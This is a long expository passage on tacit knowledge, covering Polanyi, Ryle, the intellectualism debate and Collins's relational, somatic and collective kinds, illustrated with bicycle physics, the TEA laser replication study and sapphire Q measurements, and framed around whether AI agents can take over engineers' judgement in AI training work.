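# Kinds of tacit knowledge and whether understanding of complex systems can be made explicit

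## What tacit knowledge is and what making it explicit would mean

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, formulas or diagrams, and in some cases perhaps cannot. A baker who can feel when the dough is ready has it, and so does a mechanic who can hear that a pump is about to fail. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can store in words, symbols or files and pass on without meeting, as in a recipe, a circuit diagram or a table of boiling points. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

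The distinction matters in practice wherever an organisation depends on a complex engineered system such as a reactor, an aircraft or a large body of software. Understanding such a system, as opposed to just operating it, means being able to explain it, predict it and change it successfully. Before the people who can do this retire or move on, their employer may attempt codification, or turning what practitioners know into documents, rules or code that others can use. How much codification can capture depends on how much of their understanding can be put into words.

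A recent case is the frontier training stack, which is the data, code, hardware, procedures and teams that companies use to train the most capable AI models. Engineers collect and filter a very large body of text and other data. In pretraining, the first large training run, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights) learns to predict that data, using thousands of specialised processors over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills with examples, ratings and practice tasks. Much of the stack is already written down as code, settings and logs. The work also takes a good deal of judgement, such as whether a sudden jump in the error will pass or calls for a restart, and whether a result from a small trial will hold at full size. Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, models that carry out long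 tasks by using tools, checking results and choosing the next step. An agent can read any of the company's written records that it has access to. We don't yet know whether agents can also do what the engineers never wrote down, or what those engineers will still understand after leaving the work to agents for some years. Both answers depend on what "tacit" and "explicit" mean.

### Polanyi's bicycle

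In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi summarized his idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that this sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot tell everything at one time, or that there are things we could never tell.

The standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a quite mistaken idea, and go on cycling happily. The physics is short enough to give in full. When a bicycle leans at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity tips it further over, with a turning effect proportional to g sin θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². If the rider steers towards the side of the lean, the bicycle follows a curve of radius r at speed v, and from the rider's point of view a centrifugal force pushes it upright again, with a turning effect proportional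 to (v²/r) cos θ. The mass and the height of the centre of gravity multiply both effects equally, so they drop out. The two balance when

r = v² / (g tan θ)

At 5 m/s (18 km/h), a bicycle leaning 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 m to stay balanced. At 2.5 m/s it needs a radius of about 7 m, a quarter as much, because the radius is proportional to the square of the speed. A tighter curve brings the bicycle up, and a wider one lets it keep falling. Polanyi gave a simpler rule, with the radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean, which is nearly the same for small leans.

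Even this explanation is incomplete, because at very low speed the centrifugal force is too weak to hold the bicycle up. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, a related force that depends on how fast the rider turns the handlebar then takes its place.

Children who have never heard of a tangent follow the rule every day when they ride bicycles, but an adult who cannot ride gets almost no help from learning it. To use it, she would have to measure her lean and speed, calculate the radius of the turn, turn the handlebar to match, and then start again because her lean and speed had changed.

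Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The rider attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) while relying on many small muscular acts (subsidiary awareness), which he knows only through their combined effect. If he turns his full attention to those acts, he disrupts the performance, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. The same structure appears in skills that require no physical dexterity. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still need to see patients to learn to recognise it. Polanyi also cites the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking.

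Polanyi thought that some parts of a skill can be described. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved, and a learner may benefit from hearing about them. But Polanyi denied that knowing these parts amounts to having the skill. The learner must still discover by his own effort how to combine them, because no teacher can fully tell him. Other parts are harder to identify. Polanyi mentions an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

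Polanyi then made the broader claim that all knowledge rests on tacit knowing, because a statement is of no use until someone understands it, and understanding has the same tacit structure. That may well be right, but it doesn't help distinguish one body of know-how from another, since it applies to a railway timetable as much as to a surgeon's skill.

### Ryle's regress

Some years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers some proposition, a statement that is true or false, and then acts on it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a stupid chess player whose clever opponent tells him every rule, maxim and trick the clever player can think of. The stupid player may memorise them all, recite them on demand and still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the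 position, or sees it and cannot tell what it requires.

If the expert adds a maxim about when to use the others, the opponent has to apply that one well too, so the same difficulty returns. Ryle made the same argument about reasoning, using a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him an extra premise, that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding a third or fourth premise of this kind does not help. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how", an ability that shows in what a person does with the rule.

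Ryle's regress gives a reason to think that a stock of stated facts, however large, does not amount to the ability to use them. A manual with a thousand rules on when to restart a failing training run still leaves the reader to judge which rule covers a particular failure. A further rule for choosing among them would also require judgment to apply. The regress gives no reason to think that experts hold facts that cannot be put into words, since Ryle allowed that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed.

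The regress is also only a limited problem for ordinary instruction. The sociologist of science Harry Collins drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein for his own version, that "rules can never contain all the rules for their own application". Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 "in the same way", people write 10, though the instruction allows other answers. Thornton objects that Collins makes too much of this gap. The fact that someone could doubt the next number doesn't mean anyone does, and regular drivers have no doubt about what a stop sign means. Text works well between people who already share a practice, meaning what a group does and how it judges whether that was done well. How much a document conveys therefore depends partly on who reads it.

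### Whether know-how is knowledge of facts

For a long time most philosophers sided with Ryle. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued instead that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a view called intellectualism.

Stanley and Williamson first tried to stop the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument as needing two premises. The first is that anyone who does something draws on knowledge of how to do it, and the second is that anyone who uses a known fact must first contemplate it. Stanley and Williamson accepted the first premise only for intentional actions. Hannah digests her food, for example, but digesting isn't something she knows how to do. If contemplating a fact can also happen without intention, it doesn't require know-how, and the regress ends. Against the second premise, they borrowed a point from Carl Ginet.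 Someone who turns a doorknob to leave a room acts on her knowledge that the door opens that way, and she need not say so to herself.

Their positive argument came from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" seems to have the same form, so it should be true if there is some way of riding that Hannah knows is a way for her to ride.

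The obvious objection to treating know-how as knowledge of a fact is that someone can know the fact and still lack the skill. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a non-swimmer, "That is a way you could swim." She believes him and so knows the required kind of fact, but she would still drown in the pool. Stanley and Williamson anticipated this objection. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* condenses their analysis as follows: to know how to ride a bicycle, Hannah must know, of some particular method, that she could ride a bicycle by it, and she must know this "under a practical mode of presentation". The non-swimmer meets the first condition for swimming but not the second.

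The thesis then depends almost entirely on the second clause. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the clause cannot do what the thesis requires, and other critics suspect that it presupposes the know-how it was meant to explain. Carlotta Pavese makes the most definite proposal on the intellectualist side, modelling practical representation on a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can already execute. To represent swimming practically is to have it broken down into things one can already do, so on this account a person who has the fact in the right form has the ability to swim. This saves the thesis, but it means that nobody can acquire the fact by being told it.

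*Against intellectualism* (Noë 2005) is the fullest reply to Stanley and Williamson's original paper. They had argued that know-how differs from ability, because a master pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play but cannot. Noë answers that she still has the ability but lacks a condition for using it, as she would if someone had taken away her piano. He also thinks a regress argument against intellectualism survives. To grasp a proposition, one must understand the concepts in it, such as red, and understanding a concept cannot always consist in knowing further propositions. At some point it must consist in know-how, such as being disposed to apply "red" to the right things.

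Stanley later suggested that automatic mechanisms apply the relevant facts, which drew similar objections. *Problems with Intellectualism* disputes that such mechanisms can account for skilled action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects that saying facts are "triggered" or "deployed" at the right moment does not explain why that moment was the right one, which is what the facts were supposed to explain.

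Philosophers have not settled this, but the dispute matters less than one might expect to anyone worried about losing expertise. Both camps accept that hearing the instructor's sentence does not enable the learner to swim. They disagree about how to describe what she lacks.

### Four things "made explicit" can mean

Collins came to think that the meaning of "explicit" had been neglected. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes four ways of making something explicit (elaboration, transformation, mechanization and explanation) before dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he admits that he put the list together by hard labour and would be happier with a theory that showed why there are four ways and not three or five. For an engineered system, it is more useful to ask what a written text allows a person or a machine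 to do, and the answers can differ for the same skill.

In the least demanding sense, knowledge is explicit if *a description of it exists*. The formula for r is such a description for cycling. It is correct at ordinary speeds and fits on one line. But a description can be accurate without anyone being able to work from it, as physicists found when they tried to copy a new type of laser from published accounts.

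Writing something so that *a novice can act on it* is harder. An omelette recipe meets this standard if the reader can already crack an egg and light a stove. Pavese's comparison with programs helps explain why, even for someone who rejects her conclusion. Instructions work when they end in steps that the reader can already perform. They may also have to be less exact. "Turn the handlebar towards the side you are falling to" is less precise than the formula but more useful to a learner.

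A third possibility is that *a machine can run it*. Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions than ours might ride by Polanyi's formula, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". He counts building a machine as a way of making something explicit because, he argues, nobody would build one they could not use and interpret. Neural networks weaken this argument somewhat. A company can copy a network's weights to another computer like any other file, and the copy will perform the task, but nobody can look at the numbers and state the rule it follows.

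Finally, making knowledge explicit may mean that *a reader understands why the practice works*. Someone who has followed how the two turning effects balance can predict cases she has never tried, even if she cannot ride. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same 5 degree lean at 5 m/s would give a curve with a radius of roughly 176 m. Conversely, a training team can copy a setting from an older project and use it in run after run without knowing why it has that value. The team may not notice that its documentation is incomplete until someone doubles the size of the model and has to decide whether to change the setting.

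Thornton's main objection to Collins is that if engineers built the robot cyclist, the human rider's knowledge would become less tacit under Collins's scheme, even though she would know the same things and could explain no more of them. Thornton calls this a kind of "action at a distance" and thinks it shows that Collins has analysed tasks when he meant to analyse knowledge. The objection would not trouble Collins much, since he treats knowledge as something that passes between people and has little interest in what goes on inside any one of them. But Thornton seems right that building the machine doesn't change what the rider knows, and this applies directly to AI agents. When an agent takes over a step that engineers used to carry out by judgement, the engineers may be no better able to explain that judgement than before, and it will be lost if they leave.

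## Sorting knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of making it explicit. For relational tacit knowledge, the obstacle is how people deal with one another. For somatic tacit knowledge it is the human body and brain, and for collective tacit knowledge it is the nature of society. Collins calls the three kinds weak, medium and strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. The classification can help an organisation that is about to lose an expert work out which parts of her skill somebody could still write down.

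Nobody can sort tacit knowledge into these three kinds by introspection. Collins points out that they feel the same to a learner, because in every case she has to spend time with people who already have the knowledge. The three kinds also tend to occur together, and Collins admits that his own earlier writings mixed them up.

### What counts as explicit

Collins defined "explicit" before he classified anything as tacit. To avoid arguing in a circle, he began with something that has no meaning, which he called a string. A string is any physical thing with a pattern in it, such as ink on a page, sound waves in air or marks the sea leaves on a beach. He avoided "symbol" and "icon" because both words imply meaning, which he was trying to explain. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review for the Polanyi Society's journal, the physician Henry wished Collins had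 connected the idea with strings in computing. Collins answered that he had wanted a word so general that it meant almost nothing, and that "thing" or "grom" might have been better.

A string can have an effect without anyone understanding it, as when a radio signal sets off a detonator or a computer turns stored text into shapes on a screen. Collins calls this transformation. The machine responds to the same string the same way every time, so a table pairing each input with its output would describe its behavior completely. A fixed table can also pair written words with their sounds, but not with their meanings, which shift as people use them. Someone has to interpret the string, and may lose or change some of its meaning in doing so.

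*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes the book's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can pass on, at least in part, through strings if the circumstances are right. A string that fails to teach someone may succeed if it is longer, as when an author adds a missing explanation, or if it is in another medium, as when a tone of voice makes an ambiguous instruction clear. It may also succeed if the reader changes. Most people learn very little from a wiring diagram, but would learn a great deal from it after a year's training. So when a newcomer cannot work from a manual, the manual may just be too short or the newcomer unprepared.

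Henry counts eight meanings of "cannot" in Collins's book, ranging from inconvenient to impossible. A foreman who says "you can't write that down" may mean that it would take a month, that no human reader could use the result, or that he has no idea how anyone would begin. To sort knowledge, Collins mostly needs one distinction. He claims that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do this with collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee".

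Thornton thinks Collins was wrong to start from strings. Nearly everything is a string, so nearly every cause and effect is a string transformation, and if transforming a string makes something explicit, it is hard to see what could remain tacit. Collins had already answered a similar complaint from Charles Lowney, who also reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society. He replied that he had never meant transformation alone to count as explicit knowledge, because someone must first interpret the string. Rain that cuts a channel in a hillside transforms patterns, but nothing becomes explicit until a geologist interprets the channel. The reply works, but it makes explicitness depend mostly on the interpreter. Thornton would prefer to contrast the tacit with what people can put into words or signs that their community understands, which is simpler and works just as well for most documents. Strings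 are more useful where a skill is passed on without words, as when an engineer records a welder's hand movements and plays them back through a robot.

Critics who draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger object to this starting point. Heidegger distinguished between using a thing and looking at it as an object. A carpenter at work is hardly aware of her hammer, and notices its weight and shape only when it breaks or she stops to examine it. On this view, meaning comes first, and we get a bare pattern only by stripping the meaning away. *When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough* therefore treats strings as a symptom of a badly posed problem, and concludes that what Collins calls tacit is either not truly tacit or not tacit enough. Stone, in *The experience of the tacit in multi- and interdisciplinary collaboration*, traces the fault to Polanyi, who acknowledged a debt to Heidegger but, in Stone's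 view, did not properly ground the tacit in Heidegger's philosophy.

Collins has always based his approach on the later Wittgenstein, as he repeats in *Refining the Tacit* (2013). His reply to the reviewers also addresses the charge that relational and somatic knowledge are not truly tacit. He argues that knowledge is tacit until someone makes it explicit, even if that happens next year, and that being tacit affects how people can pass it on in the meantime. This definition is enough for someone planning a handover. The Heideggerians may well be right about where meaning comes from, but it is hard to see how that would change the classification of any piece of know-how.

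### Relational knowledge

Collins says relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody could make it explicit but has not, and Collins gives five reasons why this happens.

| Why it stays tacit | Example | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A supplier keeps the temperature of a coating process from its customers | Payment, a contract or a change of owner |
| It needs showing | An inspector can point to the kind of scratch that matters but has no words for it | A visit, or a set of samples |
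| There is too much to record | A storekeeper knows where ten thousand parts are | Time and money |
| People differ about what matters | A technician never mentions that she warms up the pump, because she thinks everyone does | A question from someone who watches her |
| Nobody has noticed that it matters | A paint shop gets a smooth finish because one door is always shut | A failure elsewhere, or an experiment with the door |

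Interviews work better for some of these cases than for others. The supplier's managers know what they are hiding and need a reason to tell. The technician would tell anyone who asked, but a visitor has to know there is something to ask about, a problem Collins calls "mismatched saliences". No question would help in the paint shop, because nobody there has connected the door with the finish. They will probably find out only when a second shop copies everything else and its paint comes out rough. Collins learned to look for such details by studying physicists who were copying a laser or measuring sapphire crystals.

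He says that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". With enough effort, any single item could be made explicit, but no organisation can put that much effort into all of them. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of the book for business readers, adds that some experts are bad at explaining. It predicts that part of this knowledge will always stay tacit, because talking to colleagues is less trouble than writing everything down. Knowledge that could have been written down can therefore still be lost, as when the storekeeper retires before anyone has listed what is on the shelves.

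Relational knowledge may not be tacit at all. The science educator Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls it an interloper. If he knows something and doesn't tell a colleague, his knowledge is explicit and the colleague is ignorant, so neither has tacit knowledge. Thornton doubts that details nobody has noticed can count either. By his reasoning, if no one in the paint shop knows that the door matters, they have no tacit knowledge about it, only a lucky arrangement. Together, these objections leave little relational knowledge that would count as tacit.

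Collins could answer both by saying that he studies how knowledge moves between people, and that he thinks to know something is to be able to do it. On this view, a paint shop that consistently turns out smooth work knows how to paint. A newcomer has much the same experience whether the experienced workers are secretive, forgetful or unaware of what they know, because he gets the skill by joining them.

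In *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, Soler and Zwart (2015) propose a neater fix. They question the definition and name of relational knowledge, and suggest a name that better fits the principle they think distinguishes it. They also find a serious asymmetry between relational knowledge and the other two kinds. One way to see this is that Collins defines relational knowledge by what people have failed to do, and somatic and collective knowledge by what they are unable to do. Soler and Zwart's most useful suggestion is that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom, when, and in which of Collins's four senses of "explicit". This greatly weakens Taber's objection, since the storekeeper's knowledge can then be described as explicit for her today and out of reach for her successor next month.

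### Somatic knowledge

Somatic knowledge stays tacit because of what human bodies and brains are like. Taber can walk to the library but could not list the muscular contractions that get him there. A skilled typist slows down if she thinks about the rules she learned as a beginner. Collins attributes these limits to people rather than to typing itself, since a machine could scan a page and retype it at least as fast as any typist.

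He uses cycling on the Moon to argue that our experience of a skill depends on our bodies, and some arithmetic supports him. If the centre of gravity of bicycle and rider is about a metre above the ground, the lean of a toppling bicycle nearly triples every third of a second. No rider can measure the angle and work out how far to steer in that time. The rate of toppling varies with the square root of gravity, so on the Moon the same increase takes about 0.8 seconds. On an asteroid with a thousandth of the Earth's gravity it would take about ten seconds, which might be long enough to ride by calculation. A robot with quick sensors and motors could ride by calculation on Earth.

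Collins draws a general claim about machines from cases like this. Leaving aside what we intend and choose, he writes, "We are just like complicated cats, dogs, trees, and sieves." A sieve has no moving parts, yet it sorts stones better than a person does. If the bodily part of a skill is a sequence of causes and effects, scientists can in principle describe the sequence and engineers can build a machine that repeats it. The research might take decades, and the machine might be too large or costly to be worth building, but Collins counts those as practical difficulties. The machine would do the task without the person, though a human learner who read the scientists' description would still have to practise.

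Thornton's complaint that Collins analyses tasks rather than knowledge applies most directly to the somatic kind, since Collins treats a skilled typist and a typing robot alike. Henry's milder version is that whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the people who rely on it. Collins had conceded in his reply to the reviewers that something here was "not quite squared-away". He wants to study knowledge as a substance that passes between people, but also holds that only humans know anything. It seems safest to read the somatic label only as a prediction that a machine could do the task, which leaves open whether the person with the skill could explain it.

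Somatic knowledge may also be recoverable after it is lost. Collins stresses learning from others even for cycling, and treats someone who works it out alone as an exception. Taber thinks beginners learn mostly by falling off and trying again, because designers made bicycles to fit human bodies, and that an experienced rider mainly helps them avoid some bruises. If he is right, a generation of cyclists could disappear and the next could learn from the bicycles they left behind. Relearning a skill this way requires having the equipment and being able to tolerate the failures, so few organisations could do it for landing an aircraft.

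### Collective knowledge

Balance is enough to ride a bicycle down an empty road, but in a city a cyclist also has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction so that he lets her through without taking offence. Commoncog quotes Collins's remark that riding in Amsterdam differs from riding in London, Rome, Delhi or Beijing. He observed that people in China rode at night without lights, which Western cyclists would think suicidal. The physics is the same in every city, but a rider who moves to another one has to learn its conventions by riding among people who share them.

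Collins divides actions by whether the right behaviour stays the same. People perform a mimeomorphic action, such as a military salute, with the same behaviour each time, so anything that copies the behaviour copies the action. A polimorphic action, such as an apology, needs different behaviour in different social settings (the spelling plays on *polis*, the Greek for a city-state). Words that are enough for a spilled drink would be an insult after a car crash, and the same words repeated every morning would soon stop being an apology. A machine that plays back recorded behaviour can therefore salute, but to apologise it would have to judge the occasion.

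Collins's best-known illustration comes from *Star Trek*, where an android named Data sees the steps of a dance once and repeats them perfectly. Collins accepts that a quick enough brain could do this. He objects to Data then improvising just as flawlessly on the ballroom floor. Whether an unexpected step counts as an improvisation or as foolish, ugly or dangerous depends on the partner, the place and the current fashion. Collins thinks that only someone who has lived among people who dance could tell.

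In Collins's view, writing the conventions down and giving the machine the list would fail, however much computing power it had. Applying the list would take judgement, as Ryle's chess maxims did, and the conventions would keep changing after the list was finished. People keep up because they belong to the group that is changing them. Collins therefore calls this knowledge a property of society, which individuals draw on by taking part in its practices and above all in its language. A machine would also have to take part, as children do from birth, and when Collins wrote he knew of no way to make it do so. Commoncog notes that people absorb collective knowledge without noticing, have to practise for somatic knowledge, and find relational knowledge the hardest to acquire, which is the reverse of Collins's order of difficulty.

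Collins presents the obstacle as a limit on what anyone can foresee, although it looks like one of principle. He doubts that small steps from present knowledge will lead to a scientific explanation of society, but allows that some genius might produce one tomorrow. Until then, he treats society as Newton treated gravity, as something nobody can see or touch but whose effects are evident.

Taber is less sure that such a limit exists. If people can detect the cues that tell them what suits an occasion, he argues, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. One of Henry's examples gives this some support. He thought it probably impossible to build a machine that would reliably recognise a rash as it moved about the body, changed colour or appeared on sunburned skin, and he attributed people's advantage here to collective knowledge. He wrote before neural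 networks became good at recognising images, and spotting a rash now looks more like perception that a machine can learn. His other example, that cultures differ in how troublesome a rash must be before someone sees a doctor, has held up better. Language models, which learn from an enormous amount of what people have written to one another, raise the same doubt about collective knowledge as a whole.

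Critics also dispute Collins's view of where collective knowledge is located. He pictures brains joined by speech as one large neural network, and each person as a parasite that feeds on what the group knows. Taber replies that a parasite is separate from its host, whereas a society is made of its members, so cells in a body would be a fairer comparison. He adds that neurons pass signals directly, while people have to interpret each other's words over a noisy and intermittent connection. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* criticizes the idea that a whole group can share presuppositions, arguing that it confuses claims about logical necessity with factual claims about groups. The paper argues that a fully social account of how people understand and interpret one another would explain as much without anything collective.

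According to Commoncog, competitors could not reproduce Toyota's production system from Taiichi Ohno's 1988 account or by hiring Toyota's experts, although new recruits at Toyota picked it up quickly. For Collins, this would mean that the knowledge belonged to the workforce as a group. But the facts fit equally well if thousands of workers had each learned a part from the others, and the experts who left took only their own parts with them. On either explanation, an employer who keeps one expert from a disbanded team should expect to keep little of what the team could do.

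### Sorting a skill piece by piece

Most skills contain more than one kind of tacit knowledge, so sorting whole occupations is a mistake, one that Collins accused Lowney of making. Lowney had used a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge. He had also objected that a fighter's body may respond to a strike it has never met with a creative and correct move, which doesn't sound like a mechanism. Collins replied that both cases obviously include some collective knowledge. A martial artist could win by smashing her opponent's head with a baseball bat, but that would not be a correct move. Likewise, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

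Henry found a similar mixture in the clinic. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits, then used the recordings to interview the doctors and patients about what they had been thinking. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had failed to notice during the visit. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which patients rarely noticed. Henry thinks Collins might call that somatic, since a patient who is talking and trying to remember her symptoms has little attention to spare. One patient said that her doctor was much kinder than the last one, a judgement that requires some sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor. Henry had mostly finished the study before he read Collins, so it did not test Collins's scheme. It does suggest that people can put much of their seemingly tacit knowledge into words when they are shown a recording and asked about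 it.

The first step, then, is to divide the skill into pieces and to say, as Soler and Zwart recommend, who lacks each piece and when. Three questions will then sort most of them:

1. Could someone who has this knowledge, given time and a reason, tell or show it to the person who needs it, so that she could use it without long practice? If so, it is relational. If nobody can say what makes the difference, it is worth changing the conditions one at a time before answering no.
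2. If telling and showing are not enough, would the same performance be right in any society, so that a machine that reproduced it would be doing the job properly? If so, it is somatic.
3. Does the right performance depend on what a particular group accepts, and change when the group does? If so, it is collective.

A caretaker knows that the school boiler restarts only if he first closes a valve behind it. This knowledge is relational because he could explain it in a sentence. Knowing how to whistle is somatic. A beginner who is told to "purse your lips and blow" usually produces only air, but a whistled note is the same in every country and a machine can make one. Knowing not to whistle at a funeral is collective because it depends on local custom.

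Soler and Zwart raise the possibility, which they say Collins did not consider, that knowledge can change from one kind to another. An apprentice may pick up a trick that his master could easily have explained, and twenty years later do it automatically but no longer be able to say how.

A mechanic's ability to hear that a pump is about to fail is harder to classify. It might be relational, since she could perhaps describe the sound if somebody sat with her for a few weeks, and Commoncog classes expert intuition as relational for a similar reason. Or it might be somatic, since she might never be able to describe what her brain picks out of the noise because she has no access to it, and Collins's somatic kind covers brains as well as limbs. Soler and Zwart raise the question of individual, intellectual tacit knowledge, which does not seem to fit Collins's scheme. Her judgement looks like a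 candidate, as does much of the judgement on which complex engineered systems depend.

Her prediction from the sound of the pump can be checked, because the pump will either fail or keep running, and a machine with enough recordings might learn to make the same prediction. If she adds that the pump is good enough to run until the summer, she is also judging how much risk her colleagues will accept, which a machine couldn't learn from recordings of the pump.

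## Detecting tacit knowledge by trying to copy a device

Asking people about their tacit knowledge misses whatever they have never noticed. A better test is whether others can copy a device those people made, using the documents that describe it. If the copy works, the documents were enough for people with the builders' training. If it fails, the documents may have left something out, and comparing the copy with the original may show what it is.

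The test is clearest when nobody can mistake a failure for a success. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that the device he began with, a new kind of laser, was easy to judge because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

### The TEA laser

The device was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, which produces pulses of infrared radiation from carbon dioxide gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. A gas laser needs an electric current that spreads evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending very short pulses of current across the gas instead of along it. The pulses ended before an arc could form, and the shorter path kept the voltage manageable.

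The Canadians had a working laser early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces how other physicists then learned to build one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler model before could make another in a few days. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain why some groups failed to copy it.

In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed the physicists there in depth, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. By then about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing every quarter. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with the help of unpublished reports, though several had tried.

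Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser. Collins counted twelve such links. In four, someone moved to another laboratory for a long period, for example as a visiting fellow or a student, and the others relied on visits and telephone calls. Eleven of the twelve built on an earlier connection, such as a physicist having been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. Knowing the specifications was not enough to teach others to build the laser. Two people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

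Even a helpful teacher with a working laser could not guarantee success. Collins's later book *Changing Order* (1985), quoted in the seminar notes *Collins*, adds that learners usually needed extended contact and that some never succeeded. Learners could not tell whether they had learned enough until they switched on their own laser.

One reason was that the teachers did not know which details mattered. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current. A capacitor's discharge time rises roughly with the square root of the inductance, so quadrupling the inductance roughly doubles the pulse length and gives an arc more time to form. In the 2021 interview, Collins describes a similar fault in the leads. The circuit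 diagram was correct but did not show the length of the leads. Anyone working from it would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

With the electrodes, by contrast, people took too much care. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that if the laboratories had talked to each other, they would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, which was his highest figure for the cost of a laser's equipment.

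Nobody knew some of the things the copiers wanted to learn. The builders of a more advanced model had added trigger wires to make the electric field less even. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had expected. One of them told Collins that he had four theories of how such lasers worked, "which contradict each other". Another British group, outside the study, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Even the successful lasers were unreliable, and one physicist said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big ones because they worked perhaps one day in five.

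Rivalry made the laser harder to copy. Nearly everyone told Collins that visitors could look around whenever they liked, but when he pressed them on technical points, some admitted that they answered visitors' questions and volunteered nothing. Since visitors often did not know what to ask, this kept secrets without anyone lying. One physicist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The government defence laboratory was far enough ahead to help everybody, and most of the British groups learned from it directly or indirectly. But teaching in person took a lot of time. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for talks and appearances had stopped his development work for a full year.

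Collins offered his study of seven laboratories as an illustration and said that this field probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and experimental. He found the laboratories by asking each one to name others, which could easily miss a group that had quietly built a laser from the literature. To find such groups, he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, searched grant applications and looked for papers that cited the original work. These checks found no new laboratory, but they found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven he already knew about. If an isolated group was as easy to find as those seven, and the checks were independent, all three would have missed it about one time in five.

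The early articles were also a poor test of whether written instructions are enough to copy a device. Their authors mainly wanted to establish that they had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always showed that you had succeeded but never gave enough detail for others to do the same. While Collins was finishing his paper, a much more thorough article appeared, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a machining tool. An American university group was trying to build a laser from it. They first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and as a result changed the electrode material from aluminium to graphite. Collins did not yet know whether they would succeed, so the study leaves open whether very good instructions would have been enough.

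### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins returned to the subject with a case in which the copiers doubted the original result. The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly its vibrations die away after someone strikes it. If the object vibrates f times a second, the size of its vibration halves in a time of

t = Q ln 2 / (π f)

which is about 0.22 Q / f seconds. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q, because such a material rings with a purer tone that interferes less with the signal. A group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had been saying for about twenty years that sapphire had a Q of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. As Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes, laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the measurement.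 Until the summer of 1999 none of them got above about 5 × 10⁷. The crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so by the Moscow figure the ringing would take about 37 minutes to halve, and by the best Western figure less than five.

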